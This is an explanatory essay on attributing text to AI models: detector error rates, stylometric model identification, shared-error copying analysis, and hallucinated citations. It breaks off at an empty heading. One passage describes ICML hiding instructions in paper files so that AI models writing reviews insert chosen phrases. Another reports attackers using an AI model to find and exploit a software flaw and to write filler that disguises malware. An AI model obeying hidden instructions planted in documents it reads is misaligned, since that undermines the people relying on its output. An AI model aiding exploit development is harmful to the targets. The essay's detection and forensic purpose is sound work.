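Stylometry mostly measures small features of a text, such as how often common words appear, how long the sentences are, which stock phrases connect them and how the page is laid out. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, combines many of these features to predict who or what wrote the text.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested which features distinguish one chatbot from another. They gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It correctly identified the chatbot behind new answers 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They then removed some of the information from the answers and trained new classifiers on what remained.

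| What the classifier saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The full text | 97.1% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation or layout | 88.9% |
| Only the layout, such as headings, bold text and bullet points | 73.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Most of the signal is therefore in the choice of words. A much simpler classifier that used only the frequencies of single words and word pairs still reached 85.5 percent accuracy. Its most useful phrases were mainly transitions and emphasis, such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "based on" for Claude. Those were 2024 models, so the phrases may have changed.

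A model's style also carries over between subjects. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) found that a classifier trained on one model's text was better at recognising that model on a new subject than at recognising a different model on the old subject. Code has a style too, and style was part of the evidence for AI use in the exploit that Google reported.

Other detectors use a language model to calculate how probable each token is, and classify unusually predictable text as machine-written. This works poorly on recipes, because "bake for 35 minutes" is predictable whoever writes it.

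### Did a person or a model write it?

The best detectors now very rarely flag long English prose written by a person as AI-generated. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, compared general-purpose AI models with Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, on documents averaging 751 words. (One author works for Pangram.) Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each detected 97 percent of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none.

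With no errors in 9,687 texts, the true false positive rate is probably below about 0.03 percent, so a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of at least 3,000. Two other tests gave similar results. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction.

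These are good results, but for documents many times longer than the bread recipe. As with watermarks, a threshold set on long texts can wrongly flag far more short ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for detectors whose average score on human text doesn't change with length:

false positive rate at n tokens = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

n₀ is the text length used to set the threshold, z is that threshold in standard deviations, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. A threshold with a 1 percent false positive rate at 200 tokens has a 5 percent rate at 100 tokens and a 12 percent rate at 50. At 25 tokens, the length of the baker's note, it would wrongly flag about one human text in five.

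Janga and Zhan also tested three real detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. The table shows the results for the best one, Binoculars. It compares how predictable a text is to two related models. The likelihood ratios assume a false positive rate of 5 percent.

| Tokens | False positives with a threshold set at 200 tokens | AI texts detected with a 5% threshold set for each length | Likelihood ratio of a positive |
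|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.0% | 13.0% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% | 4.3 |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% | 5.9 |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% | 11.8 |

A positive result from such a detector on an 80-token recipe would have a likelihood ratio of about 5, assuming the recipe behaves like ordinary prose. Commercial detectors probably do better. In a University of Chicago study described in BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Pangram had error rates near zero, while open-source tools misclassified up to 78 percent of human text. The study's texts ranged from about 1,000 words to fewer than 50, according to Chicago Booth. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* reports that Pangram's error rates generally stayed below 1 percent even on short texts, but GPTZero and Originality.ai performed poorly on very short ones.

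### Whose writing gets wrongly flagged

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between kinds of text. When Janga and Zhan set one threshold for all their 50-token texts, a detector based on predictability wrongly flagged 13.2 percent of the Wikipedia passages but only 0.8 percent of the news. A laboratory testing recipes therefore needs to set its threshold using recipes.

Detectors have long been especially likely to mistake the work of second-language writers for AI text. Mikros describes an earlier study in which one detector flagged nearly 98 percent of English essays by Chinese students. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, later reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum. That finding comes from the company itself,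 and most seized notes would be shorter than the minimum.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) is the largest test on technical writing by non-native speakers. It tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts from more than 40 disciplines, before and after a professional editor had corrected the English. For manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates ranged from zero to 100 percent. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25 to 32 percent and lowered MAGE's from 17 to 8 percent, although the author and the content stayed the same. Both detectors were therefore partly measuring how polished the English was.

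Detectors can fail badly in languages other than English. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81.4 percent of the human passages as machine-written. It also tended to score human text as more machine-like than machine text. In the web study, Pangram 4 detected only 71 percent of the non-English AI texts, though that was about twice as many as the open model it was compared with. An examiner would need to test a detector on the language of the notes before relying on it.

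Even good detectors disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human. Someone who tries several detectors and reports only the most convenient verdict could mislead a court without stating anything false. Error rates also depend on which verdicts count as AI. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI and accepted lower confidence.

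Most detectors return a score with no evidence that anyone could check. General-purpose models can explain their verdicts and quote supporting passages, but the explanation may not be the real reason for the verdict. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date before modern chatbots as proof that a human wrote the text. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of the model's verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when they simply reran the test.

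### Which model wrote it?

The 97.1 percent figure from Sun and colleagues applies to models and prompts much like those in the training data. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested harder conditions, using texts of 90 to 220 words from five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. Their method, ATLAS, adapts a language model to each family's writing and compares how probable the disputed text is under each version, limiting how much any one token can affect the result. They trained it on news, encyclopedia articles, academic writing and product reviews, then tested it on patents and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites covering many technical subjects.

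| Test texts | Best earlier method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects and model versions | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New subjects | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| New model versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| New subjects and new versions | 65.3% | 74.3% |

The result for new subjects is encouraging because patents and technical answers are closer to protocols than stories are. The result for new versions means investigators should compare notes with answers from the versions available when the suspect wrote them. Style also identifies a model family more reliably than a particular model. When Sun and colleagues compared four sizes of the same Qwen model, accuracy fell to 59.8 percent.

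General-purpose models can do this task without special training. Desai and colleagues asked them to name the company behind stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98 percent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from eight other companies, no model was right more than 35 percent of the time.

### When the true source isn't on the list

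A classifier trained on the output of five models has to name one of the five, even if a sixth model or a person wrote the text. This is called the closed-set problem. A result of "Claude, 97 percent" means only that Claude fits much better than the other four, which can happen even if Claude is a poor match.

Such a classifier can misattribute text from a model that was missing from its training data. Sun and colleagues trained one without any of Grok's answers, and it attributed 82.8 percent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS on texts from only GPT, Claude and Gemini. It attributed 85.2 percent of the texts from Kimi K2.6 to Claude and 90.6 percent of those from DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT.

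One possible reason is distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, and a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, not far above chance. But a resemblance doesn't prove that one company distilled another's model, and Ko and colleagues don't claim this about Kimi or DeepSeek.

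Suppose a classifier attributes 97 percent of Claude's texts and 85 percent of Kimi's to Claude. The likelihood ratio between the two is then only 1.1, so a verdict of "Claude" is weak evidence that the text came from Claude rather than Kimi. If a suspect had run Kimi, an open-weight model, on private hardware, police might ask Anthropic for a Claude conversation that never took place.

Allowing the classifier to answer "none of these" helps only partly. Ko and colleagues tried rejecting a text if none of the adapted models fit it better than the original model did. This rule rejected 68 and 75 percent of the texts from two models unlike the candidates, but at most 0.4 percent of those from Kimi, DeepSeek and five other recent models, which are the easiest to confuse with the candidates.

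In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand and Duenyas (2025) test whether a text came from one known model or from an unknown source, such as a person or another model. They prove that the rates of false positives and false negatives fall exponentially as the text gets longer. The proof assumes that the two sources are distinguishable, but a short protocol may not contain enough text to tell them apart.

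### What remains in a page of notes

The baker's shorthand note has no sentences, no transitions and none of the chatbot's layout. A note-taker would first drop the phrases that best identified the chatbots.

Sun and colleagues measured a milder version of this loss by having another model rewrite the chatbots' answers. Accuracy was 91.4 percent after paraphrasing, 91.8 percent after translation into Chinese and 58.1 percent after summarising. If the errors were spread evenly over the other four chatbots, attributing an answer to a particular chatbot would have a likelihood ratio of about 134 for the original answers and 5.5 for the summaries.

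Even these figures overstate how well the method would work on seized notes, because Sun and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each kind of rewording. The classifier for summaries learned from thousands of summaries, all made by the same program. An examiner won't have thousands of summaries that a suspect wrote of answers from known chatbots. The results do show that patterns in a model's content, such as which points it includes and how much it explains, can remain after the wording changes.

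A page of notes may also have several sources. The baker might copy the chatbot's first two steps, add a temperature from a cookbook and write down what happened when he tried it. Mikros reports that detectors do poorly when human and AI writing alternate frequently. The examiner can't avoid this by testing each line separately, because a single line is far too short. Ko and colleagues leave texts with several authors to future work.

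The standard style of technical instructions also makes it harder to tell whether a model wrote them. People and models both write "mix", "heat" and "leave for 20 minutes", and the model learned this style from people. Bahri and Wieting point out that a model may even repeat human text from its training data verbatim. They count such text as AI-generated, but its style would be the original author's.

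Technical subject matter alone doesn't prevent detection. In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors missed at most 1 of 99 scientific passages written from a basic prompt. But each passage was 500 words of connected prose, and none of the studies here tested laboratory protocols. The most similar collection is RAID, a detection benchmark that includes recipes. According to *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), it has nearly 2,000 human-written recipes, with matching versions from 11 models, including GPT-2, GPT-4 and Llama 2. These models are too old to represent what a suspect would use now, but the human recipes would still be useful for measuring false positives.

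Some detectors try to judge who came up with the ideas as well as who wrote the words. Desai and colleagues tested this on stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98 percent of the stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30 percent. I would not expect the 98 percent figure to carry over to protocols, because a protocol has to produce a particular result, which leaves its author fewer choices than a story's author has.

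### When people start to write like models

Style is also weaker evidence of AI use if people pick up the words that models use often. Someone who reads chatbot answers every day could begin to use "delve" or "crucially" in text they write themselves.

The evidence is mostly indirect. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites estimates that AI had modified 17.5 percent of computer science papers on a large preprint site in 2024, and that at least 13.5 percent of abstracts in the medical database PubMed had been processed by a language model. Scientists therefore read a lot of AI-influenced prose. But these figures estimate how many authors used a model, and don't show that anyone's unaided writing has changed. Model use and changes in unaided writing are easy to confuse because both make the same words more common.

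Suppose 30 percent of a chatbot's recipes say "gently fold", compared with 1 percent of the recipes people wrote before chatbots. The phrase then has a likelihood ratio of 30. But if people now use it in 6 percent of the recipes they write unaided, the ratio is only 5.

This makes false positives hard to measure. Text from before late 2022 is almost certainly human, which is why many of the tests above use it, but it doesn't show how people write now, and more recent text may include AI output. Desai and colleagues ran into this problem with news articles published after the release of every model they tested. The general-purpose models flagged 0.5 to 5 percent of the articles that Pangram classified as human. The flagged articles may have come from newer models, or the detectors may have been wrong. Researchers could get cleaner data by asking volunteers to write instructions by hand under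 supervision.

### Comparing notes with the suspect's earlier writing

So far, the comparison has been with people in general. An examiner can also ask whether the notes look like the suspect's own writing, which avoids penalising someone who has always written in a plain or unusual style. The comparison would work like this:

1. Collect texts that the suspect certainly wrote, in the same language and preferably of the same kind. Recipe notes are a fair comparison for recipe notes, while emails are not.
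2. Choose the features to measure before looking at the disputed notes.
3. Measure how much these features vary across the suspect's own texts.
4. Measure the same features in chatbot answers, cookbooks and other people's notes.

Suppose 2 of a baker's 50 earlier recipes explain the reason for a step, while the disputed recipe does so with "so that it does not shock the yeast". If 60 percent of the chatbot's recipes include such an explanation, the likelihood ratio for the chatbot over the baker writing unaided is 0.60 / 0.04 = 15. But if half of all cookbook recipes also include one, the ratio for the chatbot over a cookbook is only 1.2. (All these figures are made up.)

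An abrupt change in style can therefore be good evidence that the suspect didn't compose the wording alone, but weak evidence of AI use. The suspect may have copied a manual, translated a foreign text or had help from a friend. *A sociolinguistic approach to AI detectors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about students, whose essays may change in style because somebody else wrote them. People also write differently when tired, in a hurry or writing only for themselves.

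An unchanged style doesn't prove that the suspect worked unaided. He may have put the chatbot's answer into his own words, his earlier texts may contain AI writing too, or he may have asked the chatbot to imitate his style. Epoch AI gave three models five passages by a known author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed 10 to 18 percent of the imitations overall, and 24 to 29 percent of the scientific ones. Epoch AI didn't measure how closely the imitations matched each author, so a comparison with the author's real writing might have caught some of them.

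Examiners can sometimes identify who wrote the notes by asking a model, without collecting writing samples, if the writer has published a great deal. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users. But this depends on the person's writing having been in the model's training data. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 could not identify who wrote any of 91 stories by authors unknown to it. For a suspect who has published little, the examiner would still need samples, and a few pages may be too few to establish the person's normal style.

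## Which shared steps and errors are evidence of copying?

When investigators compare an attacker's notes with a chatbot's answer, the useful evidence of copying is whatever the two had no need to share. Two working protocols for the same thing will agree on a great deal even if neither writer saw the other's. Map-makers who suspect a rival of copying have the same problem, because two accurate maps of a town should show the same streets. Some map-makers therefore draw a trap street, a small street that doesn't exist, and look for it on the rival's map.

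### Trap streets in court

In the 1990s, the Alexandria Drafting Company (ADC) sued a smaller rival, Franklin Maps, after finding some of its trap streets on Franklin's maps of the Philadelphia area. ADC's maps contained about 200 traps, mostly little dead ends. In *Alexandria Drafting Co. v. Amsterdam* (1997), Judge Gawthrop counted 81 appearances of these traps in five Franklin products and found copying "clear, beyond cavil". A former Franklin draughtsman admitted that he had traced ADC's maps.

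ADC still lost, because American copyright protects original expression but not facts, and Gawthrop treated a false street presented as real as a fact. If copyright protected false streets, nobody could safely reuse true facts from a map, because a false one might be hidden among them.

He was following Justice O'Connor's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Feist's telephone directory contained 1,309 listings identical to those in a local company's directory, including four fictitious ones that the company had inserted to detect copying. O'Connor had no doubt that Feist had copied, but the court ruled in its favour because names and numbers in alphabetical order weren't original enough to protect.

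Traps are still strong evidence of where something came from, despite these defeats. The courts were deciding whether anyone owned the copied material, while investigators only need to know whether copying took place. The four fictitious listings were better evidence of copying than the other 1,305, because a survey of the town's residents could have produced the real listings but not the fictitious ones. Traps have also led to a large settlement. According to Geography Realm's *Map Traps*, Britain's Automobile Association paid the Ordnance Survey £20 million in 2001, after the Survey used hidden "fingerprints" to show that the association had copied its maps.

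But two maps can share a false street without either map-maker having copied the other. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Copyright Easter Eggs* describes "paper streets", which a developer includes in a plan submitted to the government but never builds. Many local maps then show these streets because the plan is their common source. Later sections discuss the equivalent problem for AI models, which can pick up errors from the literature.

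Gawthrop noted that even a professional can't usually tell by looking where a map's information came from. Someone has to check the other possible sources and find what appears in only one of them. ADC's examiner did this for Franklin's 1993 atlas and listed 804 similarities in how the two companies had aligned roads and placed symbols. But he hadn't checked the county tax maps, which Franklin had also used, so some of the 804 similarities may have come from those maps.

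### Errors that join and errors that separate

Scholars of old manuscripts developed a theory of shared errors to work out which handwritten copies came from which. The method is named after Karl Lachmann, a nineteenth-century philologist, and Paul Maas set out its rules in 1927. Scholars look for what Maas called indicative errors, because two copies can share correct wording just by being faithful to the original. The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant* explains that only important errors with a single origin qualify, which rules out slips that many copyists would make.

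A joining error is an indicative error that two copies share and that is very unlikely to have arisen twice, so the copies must be related. The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* gives the example of two manuscripts of Thomas Aquinas that have "divina" (divine) where the sense requires "omnia" (all). A third manuscript has the right word, so the shared mistake links the first two.

A separating error shows that one copy does not descend from another. If copy A contains an error that copy B lacks, B may still descend from A, because a copyist may have corrected the error. Maas therefore counted an error as separating only if nobody at the time could have removed it by guesswork, according to the University of Antwerp's *error (separative)*.

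Suppose police find three versions of the bread recipe:

| Document | Salt | Yeast | Folds | Cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop file | 20 minutes in the freezer | 7 g | Eleven | Number missing |
| Notebook | 20 minutes in the freezer | 17 g | Number missing | Five |
| Phone message | 20 minutes in the freezer | 17 g | Number missing | Number missing |

The frozen salt suggests that the notebook, the message and the laptop file are connected by copying, provided that few people would think of it independently. The notebook and the message also share an error, 17 g of yeast instead of 7 g, which suggests copying between them or from a common source. The laptop file can't be the notebook's only source, because nobody could work out from it that the loaf should have five cuts. The laptop file can't come from the notebook, which doesn't give the eleven folds. Both must go back to something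 that had both numbers. The message lacks the five cuts, so it could be a copy of the notebook but not the notebook's source.

The laptop file and the message both omit the number of cuts, but that doesn't show they are connected, since anyone shortening a recipe might leave it out. If two recipes both call for 17 g of yeast, that shared mistake is evidence of a connection. A recipe that calls for 7 g could still have been copied from one with the mistake, because an experienced baker would see it and could correct it.

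The family tree therefore starts with a missing recipe that had frozen salt, 7 g of yeast, eleven folds and five cuts. One branch leads to the laptop file and the other to the notebook, and from there probably to the message. The missing recipe could be the chatbot's answer, but it could also be a blog recipe with the same features. The baker might also have written the recipe himself and pasted it into the chatbot for tidying, in which case the chatbot's answer got the error from him. Dates can show whether his recipe or the chatbot's answer came first.

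Charles Babbage, who designed early calculating machines, applied this kind of reasoning in 1827 to a book of logarithms printed in China. According to *Vlacq's tables in Chinese* (Roegel, 2012), Babbage knew of six wrong values in Adriaan Vlacq's 1628 tables that recurred in many later European tables. For the number 24,626, for example, Vlacq gave 4.3913939751 instead of 4.3913938751. The Chinese book named no source but had all six errors, so Babbage concluded that its makers had copied Vlacq. Other evidence supports his conclusion. The layout matches Vlacq's, and a Jesuit in Beijing wrote in 1742 that Europeans there had directed the work.

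Another error in the Chinese tables, in the logarithm of 80, could have misled him. Vlacq's tables contain it too, but Vlacq had copied it from Henry Briggs, so that error alone would have been consistent with either man as the source.

Joseph Bédier, a French medievalist, used the method before becoming its best-known critic. As Palumbo recounts in a handbook chapter, Bédier accepted that shared errors identify the closest relatives well but thought them much less reliable for connections near the top of the tree. He also pointed out that a lack of shared errors doesn't prove independence, and that scholars need to decide which wording is wrong before they can build the tree, even though the tree is supposed to help them make that decision.

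His last objection is weaker for protocols, because a baker can make two loaves and test whether freezing the salt matters. But his point about the top of the tree is serious, because investigators may easily show that two suspects shared notes and still be unable to tell whether those notes came from a chatbot or from the blog it was trained on.

### A protocol as a list of choices

An examiner can apply this to a protocol by breaking it into separate choices and asking how often each one appears in the chatbot's answers and in recipes that people wrote without the chatbot. The likelihood ratio is the first frequency divided by the second. The figures below are made up.

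| Choice | Type | Chatbot's answers | People's recipes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the dough rise | Necessary | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Use 7 g of dried yeast | Conventional | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| Keep salt away from the yeast | Popular but mistaken | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Make five cuts | Arbitrary | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Fold eleven times | Arbitrary | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Freeze the salt | Invented | 40% | 0.5% | 80 |

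If two bread recipes both let the dough rise, that isn't evidence of copying, because the bread needs that step. A protocol could match the chatbot's on 30 such steps, and the match still wouldn't be evidence of where the protocol came from. An examiner who reports that two methods are "90 percent identical" may therefore be counting mostly steps that any working method needs.

The 7 g of yeast is poor evidence of copying because sachets of dried yeast often hold that amount. In a similar case, ADC and Franklin had both numbered some small roads clockwise, which Gawthrop considered too unoriginal to protect. That match is also poor evidence of copying, since another map-maker might well number the roads that way. But for a different group of 18 roads, Franklin's numbering repeated ADC's except that the last two were switched. That order followed no obvious rule, so the match is much harder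 to attribute to chance.

Arbitrary choices can be strong evidence of copying even when they aren't errors. ADC's and Franklin's draughtsmen positioned new housing developments by eye, and Gawthrop thought it highly unlikely that two draughtsmen working from the same plans would draw identical alignments. The eleven folds are similar evidence, because nothing about bread leads people to choose that number.

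Errors are useful evidence of copying because they tend to be rare, so a common error is no better than a common correct step. Many bakers worry that salt will kill the yeast if the two touch, so a warning about it is weak evidence of where a recipe came from. Freezing the salt is worth 80 only because so few people do it. An examiner shouldn't assume that an absurd step is rare. The next section covers how often models repeat such an error and whether rival models make it too.

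### Features that come as a package

Suppose a handwritten recipe has the frozen salt, the eleven folds and the five cuts. Multiplying their ratios gives 80 × 30 × 5 = 12,000. Multiplying them is correct only if the features are independent in both the chatbot's answers and people's recipes, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the probability of the others.

Now suppose that everyone who freezes their salt learned to do so at one baking school. All the school's recipes include the step, and 40 percent of them also have eleven folds and five cuts. Frozen salt still appears in 1 in 200 of people's recipes, but the full combination appears in 1 in 500, not the 1 in 100,000 that multiplying the separate rates gives. The chatbot's choices are correlated too. It freezes the salt in 40 percent of its answers, and 90 percent of those have the other two features, so 36 percent of its answers have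 all three. The true ratio is 0.36 / 0.002 = 180.

An examiner can get the same result step by step by using, for each new feature, its rate among the recipes that already have the earlier ones:

ratio for all three = ratio for the salt × ratio for the folds and cuts, given the salt = 80 × (0.90 / 0.40) = 180

The folds and cuts seemed to multiply the odds by 150, but once the salt is known they multiply them by only 2.25. If the odds were 1,000 to 1 against the chatbot beforehand, the wrong calculation makes them 12 to 1 in favour, a probability of 92 percent. The correct calculation makes them about 5.6 to 1 against, a probability of 15 percent. If police learn that the suspect took classes at the school, the fair comparison is with the school's recipes. The ratio is then 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9, so the three features no longer favour the chatbot.

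Packages can form without a school. A recipe with a long, cold rise usually needs less yeast, so those two choices should count as roughly one. Repeated copying also creates packages. Because Franklin based its 1995 atlas on its 1993 atlas, the four traps in the earlier one appeared again in the later one. Gawthrop's 81 appearances therefore represent at most 77 different traps.

Multiplying probabilities as if events were independent has misled courts before. *Math on trial (Pt 1)* (Pamplin, 2015) lists this first among common mathematical errors in court cases and gives the example of Sally Clark, who was prosecuted for murdering her two baby sons. An expert at her trial treated the deaths as independent, although the brothers shared genes and a home.

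Even a correct figure can seem more conclusive than it is. In *People v. Collins*, a California robbery case, the court found that the prosecution's probability evidence had no adequate foundation. It then accepted the prosecution's figures for the sake of argument. As Fairley and Mosteller describe the court's reasoning, there was still about a 0.41 probability that a person with a rare combination of features had at least one double in the population. They also examined whether the court's model was valid. Likewise, a combination found in 1 in 100,000 recipes should turn up about ten times in a collection of a million.

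Counting how often the whole combination appears is the safest method, but a collection of people's recipes may be too small to give a precise rate. If none of 1,000 recipes written by people had all three features, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). The data would then support a ratio of at least 120, but not one as high as 12,000.

Multiplying probabilities is safe when somebody has chosen the features at random. The organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, chose them this way to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how they drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file telling AI models to use both in the review. The chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. A false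 match is more likely than that because a review contains many phrases, but a review that happened to include 20 phrases from the list would still contain both of the chosen ones only about once in 76 million times.

The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total. Nobody plants a chatbot's mistakes this way, so investigators have to measure how rare they are instead of calculating it in advance.

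### What survives rewording, and what a correction removes

Translating a recipe into French removes its watermark but keeps the instruction to fold the dough eleven times. The same happens when a friend explains the recipe by phone and the baker writes it down in his own words. The Chinese printers replaced every numeral in Vlacq's tables and left out a whole column, but his errors were still there a century later.

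Counts such as eleven folds usually stay the same when a recipe is copied. Doubling the recipe changes the amounts but not the ratio of 330 g of water to 500 g of flour. Converting units can change a value slightly, since 220°C is 428°F and most people would write 425. Examiners should compare ratios and converted values as well as the written numbers.

The copyist also has to miss the error. If the baker reads that freezing the salt is pointless and crosses out the step, the recipe loses its strongest evidence of copying. Georg Vega worked from Vlacq's logarithms, but *Vega's 1794 Table of Common Logarithms* (Hafner, 2014) notes that he removed many of the mistakes. Babbage found none of the six errors in Vega's tables, but that didn't mean Vega had worked independently.

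Checking can remove errors even if the copyist isn't trying to hide anything. Franklin's draughtsman understood that he should verify whatever he took from ADC, either in another source or by driving to the place. Either check would expose a street that doesn't exist. This may be why the 1993 atlas had only four traps among its 34,000 streets, although more than a fifth of its information came from ADC.

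A missing error is therefore only weak evidence against copying. If 40 percent of the chatbot's answers tell the reader to freeze the salt, and half the people who copy those answers drop the step, then 80 percent of copied recipes won't include it, compared with 99.5 percent of unconnected recipes, giving a likelihood ratio of about 0.8.

Errors that don't affect the result are the most likely to last. An attacker who tests a method repeatedly will probably correct the steps that make it fail but may keep the useless ones. Similarly, a baker who uses ten times too much salt will taste the mistake and fix it, but one who freezes the salt first will still get a good loaf and has no reason to stop. Map-makers choose their traps on the same principle. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Can you spot a town that isn't?*, the traps wouldn't make a motorist lose the way.

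People who correct the obvious errors often leave smaller traces. Babbage's own tables didn't contain Vlacq's six mistakes, but Roegel points out that many of their values beyond 100,000 have a wrong last digit, because Babbage copied that part from another table whose maker hadn't cared about the last digit. After ADC sued, Franklin removed every trap street from its printing negatives but left the alignments of the real streets unchanged, because its owner regarded them as facts and didn't know how he could make them different.

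## How distinctive are the errors that models make?

In May 2026, Google's security analysts concluded with "high confidence" from the text of a software exploit that a criminal group had used an AI model to help find the flaw and exploit it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mentions many comments that explain the code as a tutorial would, a layout like a textbook's, and a "hallucinated" severity score, meaning an invented rating on the standard scale for security flaws. The analysts did not believe the model was Gemini, and they named no other.

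The analysts give no error rate for their "high confidence". Some programmers write tutorial-like comments without a model's help, and a person can also make up a score. Google doesn't explain why it ruled out Gemini, although it runs Gemini and could have searched its own records. The comments and the score are better evidence that a model wrote the code than that a model found the flaw. As evidence that a model found the flaw, the analysts add that models are good at finding flaws of this type.

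In another piece of malware, Google found comments that identified some of the code as unused. The analysts think the attackers had asked a model for filler to disguise the rest. A person would have little reason to label their own filler as unused, so these comments are stronger evidence of a model's involvement than neat formatting is.

An error can point to a particular model only if that model makes it often and other models and people make it rarely. The frozen salt in the bread recipe had a likelihood ratio of 80 because, in the made-up figures, the suspected model made that error often and unaided writers made it rarely. Studies of real errors suggest that these two conditions often conflict, because the errors a model repeats tend to be ones that other models make too.

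### Invented references

Invented references are the best-measured kind of hallucination, because a database search can usually show whether a paper exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and collected 69,557 citations. The share with no confirmed match ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures overstate how much the models invented. When Naser also accepted looser matches, the range fell to 9.3 to 23.8 percent, and 71 of the 75 looser matches checked further were real papers.

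Naser put each request to each model three times. References that appeared in only one of the three answers matched a real paper 28.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for those that appeared in two or three. The pattern between models was similar. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5 percent were real, compared with 95.6 percent of those that three or more gave. Repeated references are therefore usually real, while invented ones tend to change from one answer to the next.

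*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in older models. When asked again about a reference they had invented, the models often gave a different list of authors, but they often recalled a real paper's authors accurately.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether models invent the same references. They took 50 passages from published papers that each cited a nonexistent work, removed the citation, and asked 26 models to supply it. The models generally invented a different one. On a scale where identical titles score 1, the average similarity to the published invention's title was 0.34, and the identification numbers matched in 0.1 percent of cases.

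Nobody knows which models, if any, produced the invented references that were published, or with what prompts, so the original source may not have been among the 26. The test is therefore good evidence that a second model won't invent the same reference, but weaker evidence that the model that first invented it wouldn't repeat it.

An invented reference can be strong evidence that a model was involved, rather than a human author working alone. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) describes an audit in The Lancet, also led by Topaz, which checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. The audit found 4,046 references to nonexistent work in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had such a reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers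 that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, publishing delays meant that AI-generated text couldn't have reached the archive in large amounts before mid-2024. The 2023 figure is therefore a rough guide to how often authors cite nonexistent work without a model's help. If half of a model's reference lists contained an invented reference, a model's list would be about 1,400 times as likely as an unaided author's to contain one.

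That ratio depends heavily on how researchers count. The Lancet audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier, and it doesn't rule out other reasons for the increase, such as more activity by paper mills, which sell fake research. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references of all kinds in 2.5 million papers and estimated that four large collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. It estimated 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice as many as the Lancet audit found in three years of that archive's open papers.

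Zhao and colleagues based their estimate on how far the share of untraceable references had risen above its level before language models. Authors have always produced some untraceable references by garbling a title or citing something obscure. The method therefore gives a total without showing which references a model invented. An investigator with a single reference list has no such baseline to subtract, and would have to check each reference by hand and decide what counts as an invention. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) offers a sensible rule, which counts nonexistent works and badly wrong author lists but ignores wrong years and small variations in names, because people make those mistakes too. Even with these exclusions, roughly one in twenty 2025 papers at two leading computer science conferences had at least two likely inventions.

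If an invented title never recurs, investigators can't trace it by asking models the same question again. But it would be an excellent search term for a provider that has kept its users' conversations.

### Invented package names

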